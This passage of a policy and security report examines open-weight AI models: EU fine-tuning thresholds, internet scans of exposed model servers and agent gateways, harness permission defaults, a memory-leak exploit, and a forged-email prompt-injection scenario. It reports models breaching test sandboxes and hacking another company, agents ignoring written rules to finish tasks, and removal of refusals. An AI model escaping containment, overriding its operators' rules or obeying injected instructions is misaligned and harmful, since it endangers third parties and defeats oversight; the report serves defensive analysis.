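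If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents. The Commission explains how to limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but not how to limit the safety tests. Limiting the tests would be difficult because a test measures the behaviour of the whole model.

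It is sometimes unclear who made a modification, for example when a company fine-tunes a model through a developer's or host's interface without holding the weights. The Commission would decide such cases one by one, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The bookkeeping company would clearly be the modifier if it trained downloaded weights on its own machines, but this would be less clear if a host trained and stored them for it.

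A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but another company builds it into a system for the EU market, the Commission considers the second company the provider. That company could then take on duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

### How far an ordinary fine-tune falls below the threshold

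Suppose the bookkeeping company starts with a 70-billion-parameter model that took 4×10^24 operations to train. A third of this is about 1.3×10^24. The company fully fine-tunes the model, adjusting all its weights, on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invoices and emails. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2×10^19

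The threshold is therefore about 32,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune. The table shows how much text the company would have to train on, in a single pass, to reach each threshold that might apply to this model. It includes a fixed threshold from the Commission's 2025 draft, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran put at around 3×10^21 operations.

| | Operations | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
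| The company's fine-tune | 4.2×10^19 | 100 million |
| Fixed threshold in the 2025 draft | 3×10^21 | 7 billion |
| Fallback, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3×10^22 | 79 billion |
| One-third rule, if the original figure is known | 1.3×10^24 | 3.2 trillion |

The fine-tune reaches about one-seventieth of even the draft threshold. To reach the final threshold, the company would need about a third as much text as the developer, which used 9.5 trillion tokens by the same estimate.

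The fallback is 40 times stricter than the main rule for this model. A fine-tuner who trained it on 240 billion tokens, using about 10^23 operations, would become a provider if the computing power used to train the original model were unknown, but not if the developer had published that figure. Fine-tuners who do a lot of training therefore have a reason to prefer developers that disclose the figure, or to estimate it carefully themselves.

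Compression and direct editing also fall far below the threshold, since they need little or no training. Merging is harder to classify. The arithmetic may take minutes, but when the European Commission estimates the total computing power behind a merged model with possible systemic risk, it includes the power used to train every set of weights that went into it. The guidelines leave open whether the same method applies to modifications. If it did, someone who merged two models trained with equal computing power could cross the threshold without training anything.

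In the example, neither company has a duty under these rules to document the invoice-reading model. The developer's duties cover a change only if the developer makes it or someone else makes it on the developer's behalf. The bookkeeping company is not a model provider, although it may have other duties as the supplier of a finished system. The importer might therefore receive accurate documentation of a different model from the one it is running.

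### Is computing power the right measure?

The European Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities but uses it for practical reasons. Very many people modify models, and most can estimate how much training they did more easily than they can measure how the model's abilities changed. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. Listing every ability that might matter would be unworkable.

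The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. A fixed threshold would cover someone who trained a large model on a modest amount of text but not someone who trained a small model on much more.

The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to use a significant amount of new data, which may matter for the copyright policy and the training summary. This argument is convincing for those duties, because a fine-tuner who has added little data has little to summarise, and requiring the full paperwork from everyone who compresses a model would discourage useful work.

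The compute rule is much less convincing for safety. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, need negligible computing power and so escape the rule. Training on the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used would take far less compute than any threshold in the table. Someone who removed a model's refusals in an afternoon would therefore not become a provider, though a fine-tuner who trained it on trillions of tokens of medical text could.

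One of the Commission's reasons partly answers this objection. The Commission argues that the developer of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change that risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Removing refusals takes little compute and is common, so a developer could hardly claim it was unforeseeable. On this reading, the developer keeps the duty and must consider before release what the model could do without its safeguards.

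But that duty applies only to models with systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so unless the Commission designated it as such a model for other reasons, neither its developer nor the bookkeeping company would have to assess what happens when its safety training fails. Gomes makes a similar point about small models that people can run and modify on their own computers.

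Computing power is only an indicator of whether a fine-tuner becomes a provider. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk significantly, however little training this takes. Its *General FAQ* weakens this argument, since it describes fine-tuners as becoming providers "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

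Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover almost every hobbyist. And the person who removed the safeguards would mainly have to document the change and the data used, which would not make the model any safer.

Of the alternatives Gomes lists, retesting a model's safety after modification addresses the problem most directly. Testing everything would be expensive for hobbyists who compress models. A narrower rule could require companies that sell modified models for use in agents to repeat the developer's published safety tests and disclose the results. The bookkeeping company could then tell the importer whether its model had become easier to fool with a forged email. People who remove safeguards on purpose would probably ignore the rule, but it would help with careless fine-tuning.

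Gomes also suggests legal liability for those who deploy modified models, and controls built into computer chips. Chips could keep verifiable logs of training runs and limit how much computing power people could use without such a log. Like the one-third rule, the limits would do little about the removal of safeguards, because removing them takes hardly any computing power. Logging every small training run might catch it, but would require monitoring many ordinary computers. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties would be obstacles.

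The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. It expects more fine-tuners to become providers if they use more computing power, and it may change its approach as the technology develops. For now, an operator who wants to know how a modified model behaves will usually have to ask the fine-tuner or test the model.

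## What do internet scans show about how open models are served?

Nobody keeps a register of the people who run open-weight models on their own machines. But some leave their serving software reachable from the internet without a password, and security researchers can find and count those servers by scanning. The scans show a lot about network settings but much less about which tools agents can use.

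### How a model server listens for requests

Serving software waits for requests from other programs at a network address and a port, a number that distinguishes one service on a machine from another. By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, port 11434. This address, also called localhost, can be reached only from within the machine, so a harness must run on the same computer to use the model. To let other computers connect, the operator changes one setting, usually to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's network connections.

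Suppose the contractor who set up the importer's agent installs Ollama on an office computer, then changes the setting to 0.0.0.0 so the warehouse staff can use the model too. Whether strangers can also connect depends on the rest of the network. An office router normally blocks incoming connections unless somebody has configured it to forward them. A rented cloud machine often has a public address, and then only a firewall can block connections from the internet.

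A server can also become public while Ollama keeps its default address. Ollama publishes short instructions for forwarding outside requests to the local server through a web proxy or a tunnelling service such as ngrok. The sample commands do not add a login.

Ollama has no built-in authentication, as Elastic warns in *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule for detecting exposed servers. Ollama accepts a key so that it works with programs written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's services, but its documentation describes the key as "required but ignored". An operator who wants a login has to put another program in front of Ollama. The lack of authentication does little harm while only programs on the same machine can connect, but it means that one network setting may be the operator's only protection. vLLM can require a key, but the operator has to turn that option on.

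Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, make the setting easier to get wrong. The usual command for starting Ollama in a container, which *Ollama Docker* reproduces, publishes port 11434. Unless the operator specifies a local address, Docker accepts connections to a published port from every network the machine is on. In an online discussion of exposed Ollama servers, a programmer called meltyness described changing firewall rules by hand to keep a container private, before learning that the Docker command could restrict access itself. A less careful operator could copy the standard command without realising that it changes who can connect.

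### What SentinelLABS and Censys found

The most detailed scan is *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) published with Censys, an internet-mapping company, in January 2026. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were visible only briefly. Thirty-six percent appeared just once and contributed less than 1% of the observations. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of observations. Among all the hosts, SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 highly capable ones that were available 87% of the time on average. These would be the most useful to someone looking for free computing power.

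It is hard to tell how many of the servers are in homes. One classification put 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A broader classification put 32% on telecom or residential networks and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. Home providers may also change a customer's IP address from time to time, so the total could count the same computer more than once.

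The operators are scattered, but they run similar models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families by every count the researchers used. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and 72% of the compression formats the researchers saw stored weights at about four bits. SentinelLABS points out that a flaw in one popular format could therefore affect many unrelated operators at once.

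At least 201 hosts used a standard system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the researchers could see only the prompts that servers returned. The count is also a poor measure of how many models have been fine-tuned to stop refusing requests, since these need no special prompt.

Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, 22% could process images, and 26% had models designed to reason in several steps. The tool-calling figure has attracted the most concern and is the easiest to misread.

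### Why the counts range from 1,139 to 300,000

In September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reported 1,139 exposed Ollama servers. Cisco's researchers found them by searching Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, for Ollama on its default port. They then sent each server a simple test question, and 214 (18.8%) answered. Cisco reports that the others had no model running, though a stranger might still be able to upload one.

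Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on a single day in the same month. Censys scans every port, and over a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were not on the default one. The servers on other ports explain only a small part of the gap. Cisco acknowledges that it could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed and correctly identified as Ollama.

Some of the 21,100 Ollama hosts were probably honeypots, decoy servers set up to observe attackers. More than half of the hosts were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those ran at least 49 services. No Ollama host at Hetzner, a large German hosting company, ran more than 26. A machine that appears to offer dozens of unrelated services is more likely to be a honeypot than a real model server, so Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. When the researchers sent these servers questions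 about their purpose and their prompt, about 1,500 replied to at least one.

The SentinelLABS total is larger mainly because it counts every host that appeared over 293 days. Its 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day, which is the most hosts that could have been visible on an average day. That limit is close to the 21,100 hosts Censys found before it removed likely decoys. SentinelLABS does not mention a similar filter, so its total may include many decoys.

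Later figures are less well documented. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports that a researcher found about 25,000 servers in April 2026, including 7,600 in the EU. The article calls this a 22-fold increase in seven months, but that is relative to Cisco's count. Relative to Censys's unfiltered count from the same month as Cisco's, the increase is about 18%, which a difference in method could easily explain. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a May 2026 advisory from the security company Cyera, puts the number at about 300,000 but does not explain where the estimate came from.

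| Source | Period | What it counted | Exposed servers | Answered a test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Servers in Shodan's index on the default port | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Servers on any port | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | Every host seen during the period | 175,108 | Not reported |
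| AI Productivity | April 2026 | One researcher's scan | About 25,000 | Not reported |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not explained | About 300,000 | Not reported |

The better-documented counts suggest that roughly 10,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet on a typical day, and that fewer than one in five would have responded to a prompt from an outside user.

These counts don't show what share of operators expose their servers, because nobody knows how many Ollama servers exist. Cyera reports 100 million downloads of the Ollama container, but one operator can download it many times. If the importer's server is behind an office router, the scans miss it, however badly the contractor has configured the agent. The counts also leave out vLLM and other serving programs, which may have different kinds of users.

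### What the "tools" label measures

The summary of the SentinelLABS study describes nearly half of the hosts as configured with tool-calling capabilities that let them execute code and reach other systems. The body uses the more cautious word "advertise", and Ollama's documentation supports only that wording.

A scanner checks what a host can do by asking Ollama for details of a particular model. According to Ollama's *Show model details*, the reply includes a "capabilities" field that lists the features the model supports. The example reply, for a version of Google's Gemma, lists text completion, thinking and vision. The reply has no field for tools that the operator has connected. pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026), documentation generated from Ollama's source code, likewise describes the function behind the list as returning "the capabilities that the model supports".

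Ollama's "Tools" label reflects how developers trained the model. Spring AI's *Function Calling*, a guide for Java programmers, explains that developers train these models to recognise when a function would help and to write the request in the right format. Ollama could not easily report which tools an operator has connected because, like vLLM, it leaves the harness to define the tools and run the calls.

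Suppose a student downloads Alibaba's Qwen3 to practise Spanish and connects it to nothing, while the importer uses the same model in an agent that holds the key to its payment records. Both servers advertise "tools", and the importer's server would still do so if the importer removed the key. The 48% is therefore the share of exposed hosts that have a model that could run an agent. It does not measure how many of them do, and it will probably rise as people download newer models, even if none of them connects a tool.

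A stranger who reaches the importer's Ollama server can send it a tool description and receive a tool call, but the stranger's own computer would have to run that call. The request does not pass through the importer's harness, so it does not let the stranger use the key to the payment records.

Some hosts had both a chat model and an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it. SentinelLABS infers that some of these hosts search internal files, and warns that a stranger could query them for passwords. But a separate program normally searches the files and passes the relevant text to Ollama. A question sent straight to Ollama would bypass that program, so the warning applies mainly where operators have also exposed the search program.

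An exposed server can still endanger the tools indirectly. A public list of Ollama flaws on pkg.go.dev (2026) includes missing authentication that lets attackers manage the models on a server. An attacker might replace the importer's model with a tampered one of the same name that generates a request to change a supplier's bank details. The harness would process the request as if it came from the usual model, and would carry it out if the contractor had turned off the manager's approval. Whether this attack works depends on permissions in the harness, which a scan of Ollama's port does not reveal.

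To find out how many of the 175,108 hosts have tools connected, researchers would need to examine the harnesses or ask the operators.

### The 2026 memory leak

On 5 May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that put data on exposed servers at risk even if the model had no tools. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, and an attacker could exploit it with three requests and no password.

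The attacker first uploads a model file whose stated size is far larger than the data it contains, then uses Ollama to create a model from it. Ollama doesn't check the stated size, so it reads past the end of the real data and copies whatever is next in its memory into the new model. Finally, the attacker uses Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the result to a server they control.

The leaked memory could include users' questions, the operator's instructions, and environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords and keys. If the importer ran its agent on an exposed server, the attacker might obtain suppliers' emails and the results of earlier tool calls. According to Ollama, its program inherits the user's environment variables on Windows. If the contractor had stored the key to the payment records in one of them, the attacker could steal it and change the records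 without using the model.

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama released a fix on 25 February, almost ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw publicly. Operators who had updated by then were already protected against it, so some of the 300,000 exposed servers in Cyera's estimate may not have been vulnerable. The advisory does not include an estimate of how many had the fix.

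Operators may have updated slowly. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows, but the user has to restart the program. On Linux, which many rented servers use, the operator has to run the installer again. In May, the Windows updater had unpatched flaws, and NewMaxx advised users to turn automatic updates off. Installing new versions by hand was then safest, but an operator could easily forget to do it.

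Cyera also states that Ollama listens on all network connections by default. Ollama's documentation and *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, both contradict this for an ordinary installation, though Cyera may have had containers in mind. The default matters because a maker that ships a program open to every network shares the blame for exposed servers, whereas more of the blame falls on an operator who had to open it.

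### Who is behind an exposed server?

The scans provide good evidence that many operators have no working access control. Cisco and Censys tested this directly by sending questions to servers, and about 1,700 in total answered without requiring a login, although some servers may be counted twice. Few operators would knowingly pay for the electricity that strangers use, though some may have meant to offer a public service.

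Finding these operators is harder. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% of hosts by type of infrastructure or 19% by type of network, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. These percentages are a poor measure of how many operators outsiders can identify. The owner of the network an unclassified address belongs to may know the customer, while a classified address may reveal only that the server is in a home or a data centre. The share of operators a researcher could not name is probably much higher than 19%.

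Cisco found that the names of some customised models were enough to identify who was hosting them. In other cases, a name would not be enough to establish who is responsible. Censys found exposed servers at two companies that had probably set them up for customers, and it could not tell how much control the customers had. One of those customers might be like the importer, whose contractor holds the only administrator account.

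A researcher who found the importer's server on a rented cloud machine could report it to the hosting provider, which can contact its customer or disconnect the machine. If the server were in the importer's office, the researcher would probably see only a telecom company's IP address. The company could match the address to a subscriber, but it would not normally give the name to a stranger, and it could not change Ollama's settings. It could forward a warning, but this would help only if someone at the importer read it and knew to call the contractor.

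## How much tool access do operators give agents built on open models?

An exposed model server lets strangers query a model, but the harness determines what the model's output can change. If the importer's contractor moved the agent to a different harness and kept the same weights, the difference in default settings alone could take the agent from asking permission for every action to running any command on the office computer.

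### What harnesses allow by default

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people use through messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's machine, connects to these apps and holds their credentials. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt.

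OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is almost as permissive. The base policy in OpenCode's *Permissions* allows every action but asks before reading ".env" files, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. But the rule covers only the file-reading tool, so a shell command could print the same file without a prompt.

OpenHands, another open-source programming agent, is stricter. When people run it as a local server, it puts the agent in a Docker container by default, according to its *Docker Sandbox*. Its command-line program asks the user to confirm every action.

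All three can run open-weight models. The table shows their defaults and how much a single setting can change.

| Harness | Where commands run | When a person must approve | What the agent can reach | Effect of one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | On the operator's machine | Never, for commands | The user's files, including any keys stored in them; services connected to the gateway | Sandbox mode moves tools into a container, which has no network access by default |
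| OpenCode | On the operator's machine | Before reading ".env" files | Files inside and outside the project folder | One rule makes it ask before every shell command |
| OpenHands | In a container, for the local server | Before every action, on the command line | In the container, the folders the operator has shared with it | "Process" mode removes the container; "always-approve" removes the prompts |

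OpenClaw's makers describe running commands without asking for approval as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator, not a vulnerability in itself. That is reasonable for someone who types every instruction, but the importer's agent also reads email, so strangers can send text to the model. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to block several tools, including those for reading the gateway's settings and scheduling jobs, but operators have to find and apply this advice themselves.

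Pi, a deliberately minimal coding harness, has no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* reports the argument in Pi's documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a fair point for programmers who then run Pi in their own container, but the importer's contractor might not use one.

Hermes, a harness from the AI company Nous Research, takes a middle course by refusing a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. Other harness makers could copy this without annoying many users. It would not help with the forged email, however, because no list of dangerous shell commands includes a routine update to a supplier's record.

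Stricter defaults are practical, since popular harnesses have them. Codex runs local tasks in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*. Alibaba's coding harness asks before it changes files or runs shell commands, according to Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*. Alibaba cannot control what people do with its Qwen weights, but it can set a cautious default for people who also use its harness.

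### How many agent gateways are exposed?

An exposed OpenClaw gateway can be more dangerous than an exposed Ollama server, because the gateway holds credentials and runs tools. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 gateways reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026. Censys found them by searching for web pages titled with either of the project's two earlier names. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, most of the gateways required an access token, so a stranger who found one could not normally use its tools.

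Other researchers soon published higher counts. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight saw more than 30,000 gateways between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another security company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses and considered 63% of them vulnerable. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, put the total above 135,000 and called this a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. Most of the jump probably reflects how the researchers counted, since it is unlikely that so many people exposed a gateway within hours.

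By late March, estimates of the number of gateways differed by a factor of eight. Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on how to classify AI agents, repeats reports of about 500,000 from around the same time, with more than 15,000 open to known attacks. The lower figure is more credible because Censys identifies the software from how each server responds, while the higher figure is second-hand.

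OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections by default, and according to its current documentation it will not listen for other connections without a working login. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes with Docker, deployment on cloud machines and deliberate choices by users. In each case, the operator or someone working for them has changed where the gateway can be reached from. The maker's choice to leave the sandbox off then determines how much damage an intruder could do.

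*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in security reports about OpenClaw using a standard catalogue of software flaws. Access problems, such as weak logins, permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their permissions, made up 35.3%. Injection, including prompt injection, made up 16.7%. Unsafe execution, for example when an untrusted add-on inherits the agent's privileges, made up 11.7%.

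One user in that study had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can send to any channel the operator has configured, regardless of where the request came from. The percentages are shares of reported weaknesses, so they don't show how many operators have each problem. People also notice a stray message more easily than a hidden instruction, so injection may look rarer than it is.

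### How well do operators protect tool servers?

Agents often reach their tools through separate servers that use the Model Context Protocol. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, for such servers in July 2026. He confirmed 640 on the public internet and tested the behaviour of 414.

Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls. He also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to read databases and reach internal cloud services.

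The OAuth figure overstates the problem somewhat. A server can require a simple key instead, and some servers, such as those that search public documentation, don't need a login. The shell tools are more worrying because few operators would knowingly let strangers run commands on their machines. But there are more of these tools than servers, so some servers must have several, and the share of operators who made this mistake could be small.

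Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later. He infers that developers publish these servers quickly and without a security review. Some may instead have been short experiments or have run on free hosting that shuts down when idle.

The importer's payment tool would probably not appear in a scan like this. Many tool servers are local programs that the harness starts as needed, and outsiders can't connect to them. Padilla points out that a local server runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's files and environment settings. A tool for matching invoices could therefore reach a payment key that the contractor had stored for something else.

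### What do configuration files reveal?

Some coding agents read their permissions from a file in the project folder, and programmers often publish that file with the rest of the project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (January 2026) suggests that researchers use these files to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely.

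Such a comparison would miss a lot, because when a file doesn't specify a setting, the agent uses its harness's defaults or the user's personal settings, which programmers usually keep elsewhere. An OpenCode user and an OpenHands user could therefore publish equally empty files while their agents have very different powers. Harnesses also differ in whether they enforce what a file declares. According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the list in an agent's definition file, while Codex does little or nothing to enforce such a list.

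After adjusting for copies of whole projects, the same study found that 10.1% of the configuration files it collected were exact duplicates of others. People evidently reuse each other's settings, and the importer's contractor might likewise copy a file from an online tutorial. If the tutorial's writer had turned approvals off to save time, the importer would inherit that setting even though no one at the firm chose it.

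### Do people read approval requests?

The most detailed usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally runs the company's closed models. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

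A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

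Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed six that people caught, and another 110 got past both. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, which it published when it made the automatic reviewer the default on several plans. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. The difference is still too large for either factor to explain easily.

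People are more careful with larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans. The importer's manager would see a request to change bank details only a few times a year, so reviewing one would be much more like reviewing a plan than approving routine commands. The habit of clicking "yes" is therefore a good reason to limit approval requests, but not to drop them for payments.

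An operator who moves to an open-weight model may also lose the automatic reviewer. OpenHands offers a similar reviewer, in which a language model rates each action's risk and a person approves only the risky ones. *Harness Engineering* describes a version in which the agent rates its own actions. A model misled by a forged email may well rate the resulting payment change as safe. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges that models can be manipulated. OpenHands also offers fixed rules that look for known threats, such as commands that delete files or run downloaded programs, but these would probably let a payment change through too.

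### How much of this concerns open-weight models?

Very little of this evidence is specific to open-weight models. A scan can identify OpenClaw from its web page, but the page doesn't show whether it runs Kimi K3 or a closed model. A tool server responds to any harness that connects, so finding one doesn't reveal the model either. Anthropic's figures describe users of a closed model who mostly write software. They are good evidence about how people handle approval prompts, but not about how often self-hosting operators turn those prompts off.

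The available measurements do not show whether operators of open-weight models are more or less careful than average. Operators might be more careful because some choose self-hosting for privacy and have the skills to set it up. But no hosting provider requires oversight, and a harness such as OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval unless operators configure it to, so they might also be less careful.

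One recent experiment did include an open-weight model. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules and turned off their permission prompts. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. When the rules conflicted with completing a task, three agents completed the task and one followed the rules.

Dhuri also put a gate in front of a mock service. The gate blocked and logged forbidden requests regardless of what the agent had read. The experiment was small and concerned programming, but it illustrates why AWS's gateway checks tool calls outside the model. If the contractor only writes "never change bank details without approval" in the agent's instructions, the model may not follow them.

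### Two disputed test environments

In August 2026, two companies that test AI models were involved in incidents that people described as models escaping their test environments. In both cases, the organisation running the environment had not developed the model.

The first involved Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. An outside company, Irregular, tested the model's hacking ability for Meta and ran the test environment. During testing, the model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. The Information first reported the breach, citing unnamed sources (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach on 5 August, but Meta had not publicly confirmed which of its models was involved, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*. Muse Spark 1.1 had been available to the public since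 9 July (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally made internet access available. It also told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that the incident "wasn't a sandbox escape". Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all pointed to problems in Irregular's set-up.

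Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, to prevent misunderstandings. This suggests that Irregular and its customers did not always share an understanding of what the models could reach. Irregular also plans to review more of the models' actions by hand. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, in which even a model doing its assigned task looks like an attacker.

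Meta's explanation did not satisfy US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester. In a letter of 7 August, she called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked Meta what isolation it had required, whether its staff had watched the tests in real time, and who at the company could approve running a model with weaker safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Irregular controlled the network setting, but Meta chose the contractor and could have made its own checks a condition of the work. Both companies could reasonably have had a containment duty.

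The second incident involved Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity research company, announced that K3 had escaped the sandbox in a test the company ran independently. Frontier had built the test environment with free software from the UK AI Security Institute. K3 did not try to break into another company, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model's lack of guardrails.

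The UK AI Security Institute replied that it had taken no part in the test, that its software had no inherent vulnerability, and that Frontier's configuration had caused the problem. It also said Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. Nobody accepted fault in these accounts, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or Reuters, whose report The Standard published as *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*.

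| | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Closed | Open-weight |
| Who ran the environment | Irregular, for Meta | Frontier Security, independently |
| Who made it public | The Information, then Meta | Frontier Security |
| Whom the parties blamed | Meta blamed Irregular's configuration | Frontier blamed the model; the UK AI Security Institute blamed Frontier's configuration |
| Who accepted fault | Irregular, for the internet access | Nobody |

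MacCarthy cites the K3 test as evidence that open models can misbehave in the same way as closed ones. That is plausible, but a disputed test with no published evidence adds little support. The case better shows how responsibility changes when anyone can download a model. Meta could demand an explanation and changes to the set-up because it had a working relationship with Irregular, while Moonshot could do neither because it had no part in Frontier's test. Even if Singer is right about K3's guardrails, only Frontier could have checked the sandbox before the test began.

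The importer is in much the same position as Frontier. It runs one organisation's model in another's software, and if its agent does damage, each maker can plausibly blame the importer's configuration.

### What a careful operator would do

The importer can limit its agent in several ways, most of which cost little. The table shows how well each would protect against the forged email.

| Control | Would it stop the forged email? | Cost in convenience |
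|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a key that can read supplier records but not edit bank details | Yes | Someone enters the few genuine changes by hand |
| Require a manager to approve each change, after calling the supplier on a known number | Yes, if the manager makes the call | A delay of hours or days for each change |
| Let one agent read email and another handle payments | Only if the first cannot pass on the false details unchecked | More set-up, and a person to check what passes between them |
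| Run scripts in a container | No, but it limits damage to office files | Some scripts fail until the contractor shares the right folders |
| Block outgoing connections except to approved addresses | No, but it makes stealing data harder | The contractor must approve each new website or service |
| Limit who can message the agent, and keep the gateway off the public internet | No, because the email arrives through a permitted channel | Staff outside the office need a secure connection |
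| Keep logs where the agent cannot change them | No, but someone may notice before the next payment | Storage, and time to read them |

The first control is the most worthwhile for this firm because suppliers rarely change banks, so letting the agent edit their details saves almost no work. A small business can often just withhold a dangerous power from an agent, though people debating approvals often assume the agent needs it and ask who should supervise its use. Withholding it works only if the accounting system offers a key with limited permissions and the contractor keeps the full-access key where the agent can't read it.

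If the importer does want the agent to make these changes, it can require approval for that tool alone. In OpenCode, the contractor would add one rule that sets the payment tool to "ask". The manager should then choose "allow once" for each request, because "allow always" saves a lasting approval for the project, which could let a later forged change through without a prompt.

OpenClaw takes more work to configure. Its makers advise operators to restrict who can message the agent first, and then to tighten its tools and sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes a "non-main" sandbox setting that leaves the operator's main session on the host machine, so the contractor would need to choose "all" to cover every session. Even then, plugins run inside the gateway and outside the sandbox, so the importer's payment tool would run outside it too if added as a plugin.

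OpenClaw agents on the same gateway can message each other by default, and an agent outside the sandbox can read the sessions of one inside it. If the contractor split the work between two agents without turning off both kinds of access, the agent that reads email could pass a thief's instructions to the agent that handles payments.

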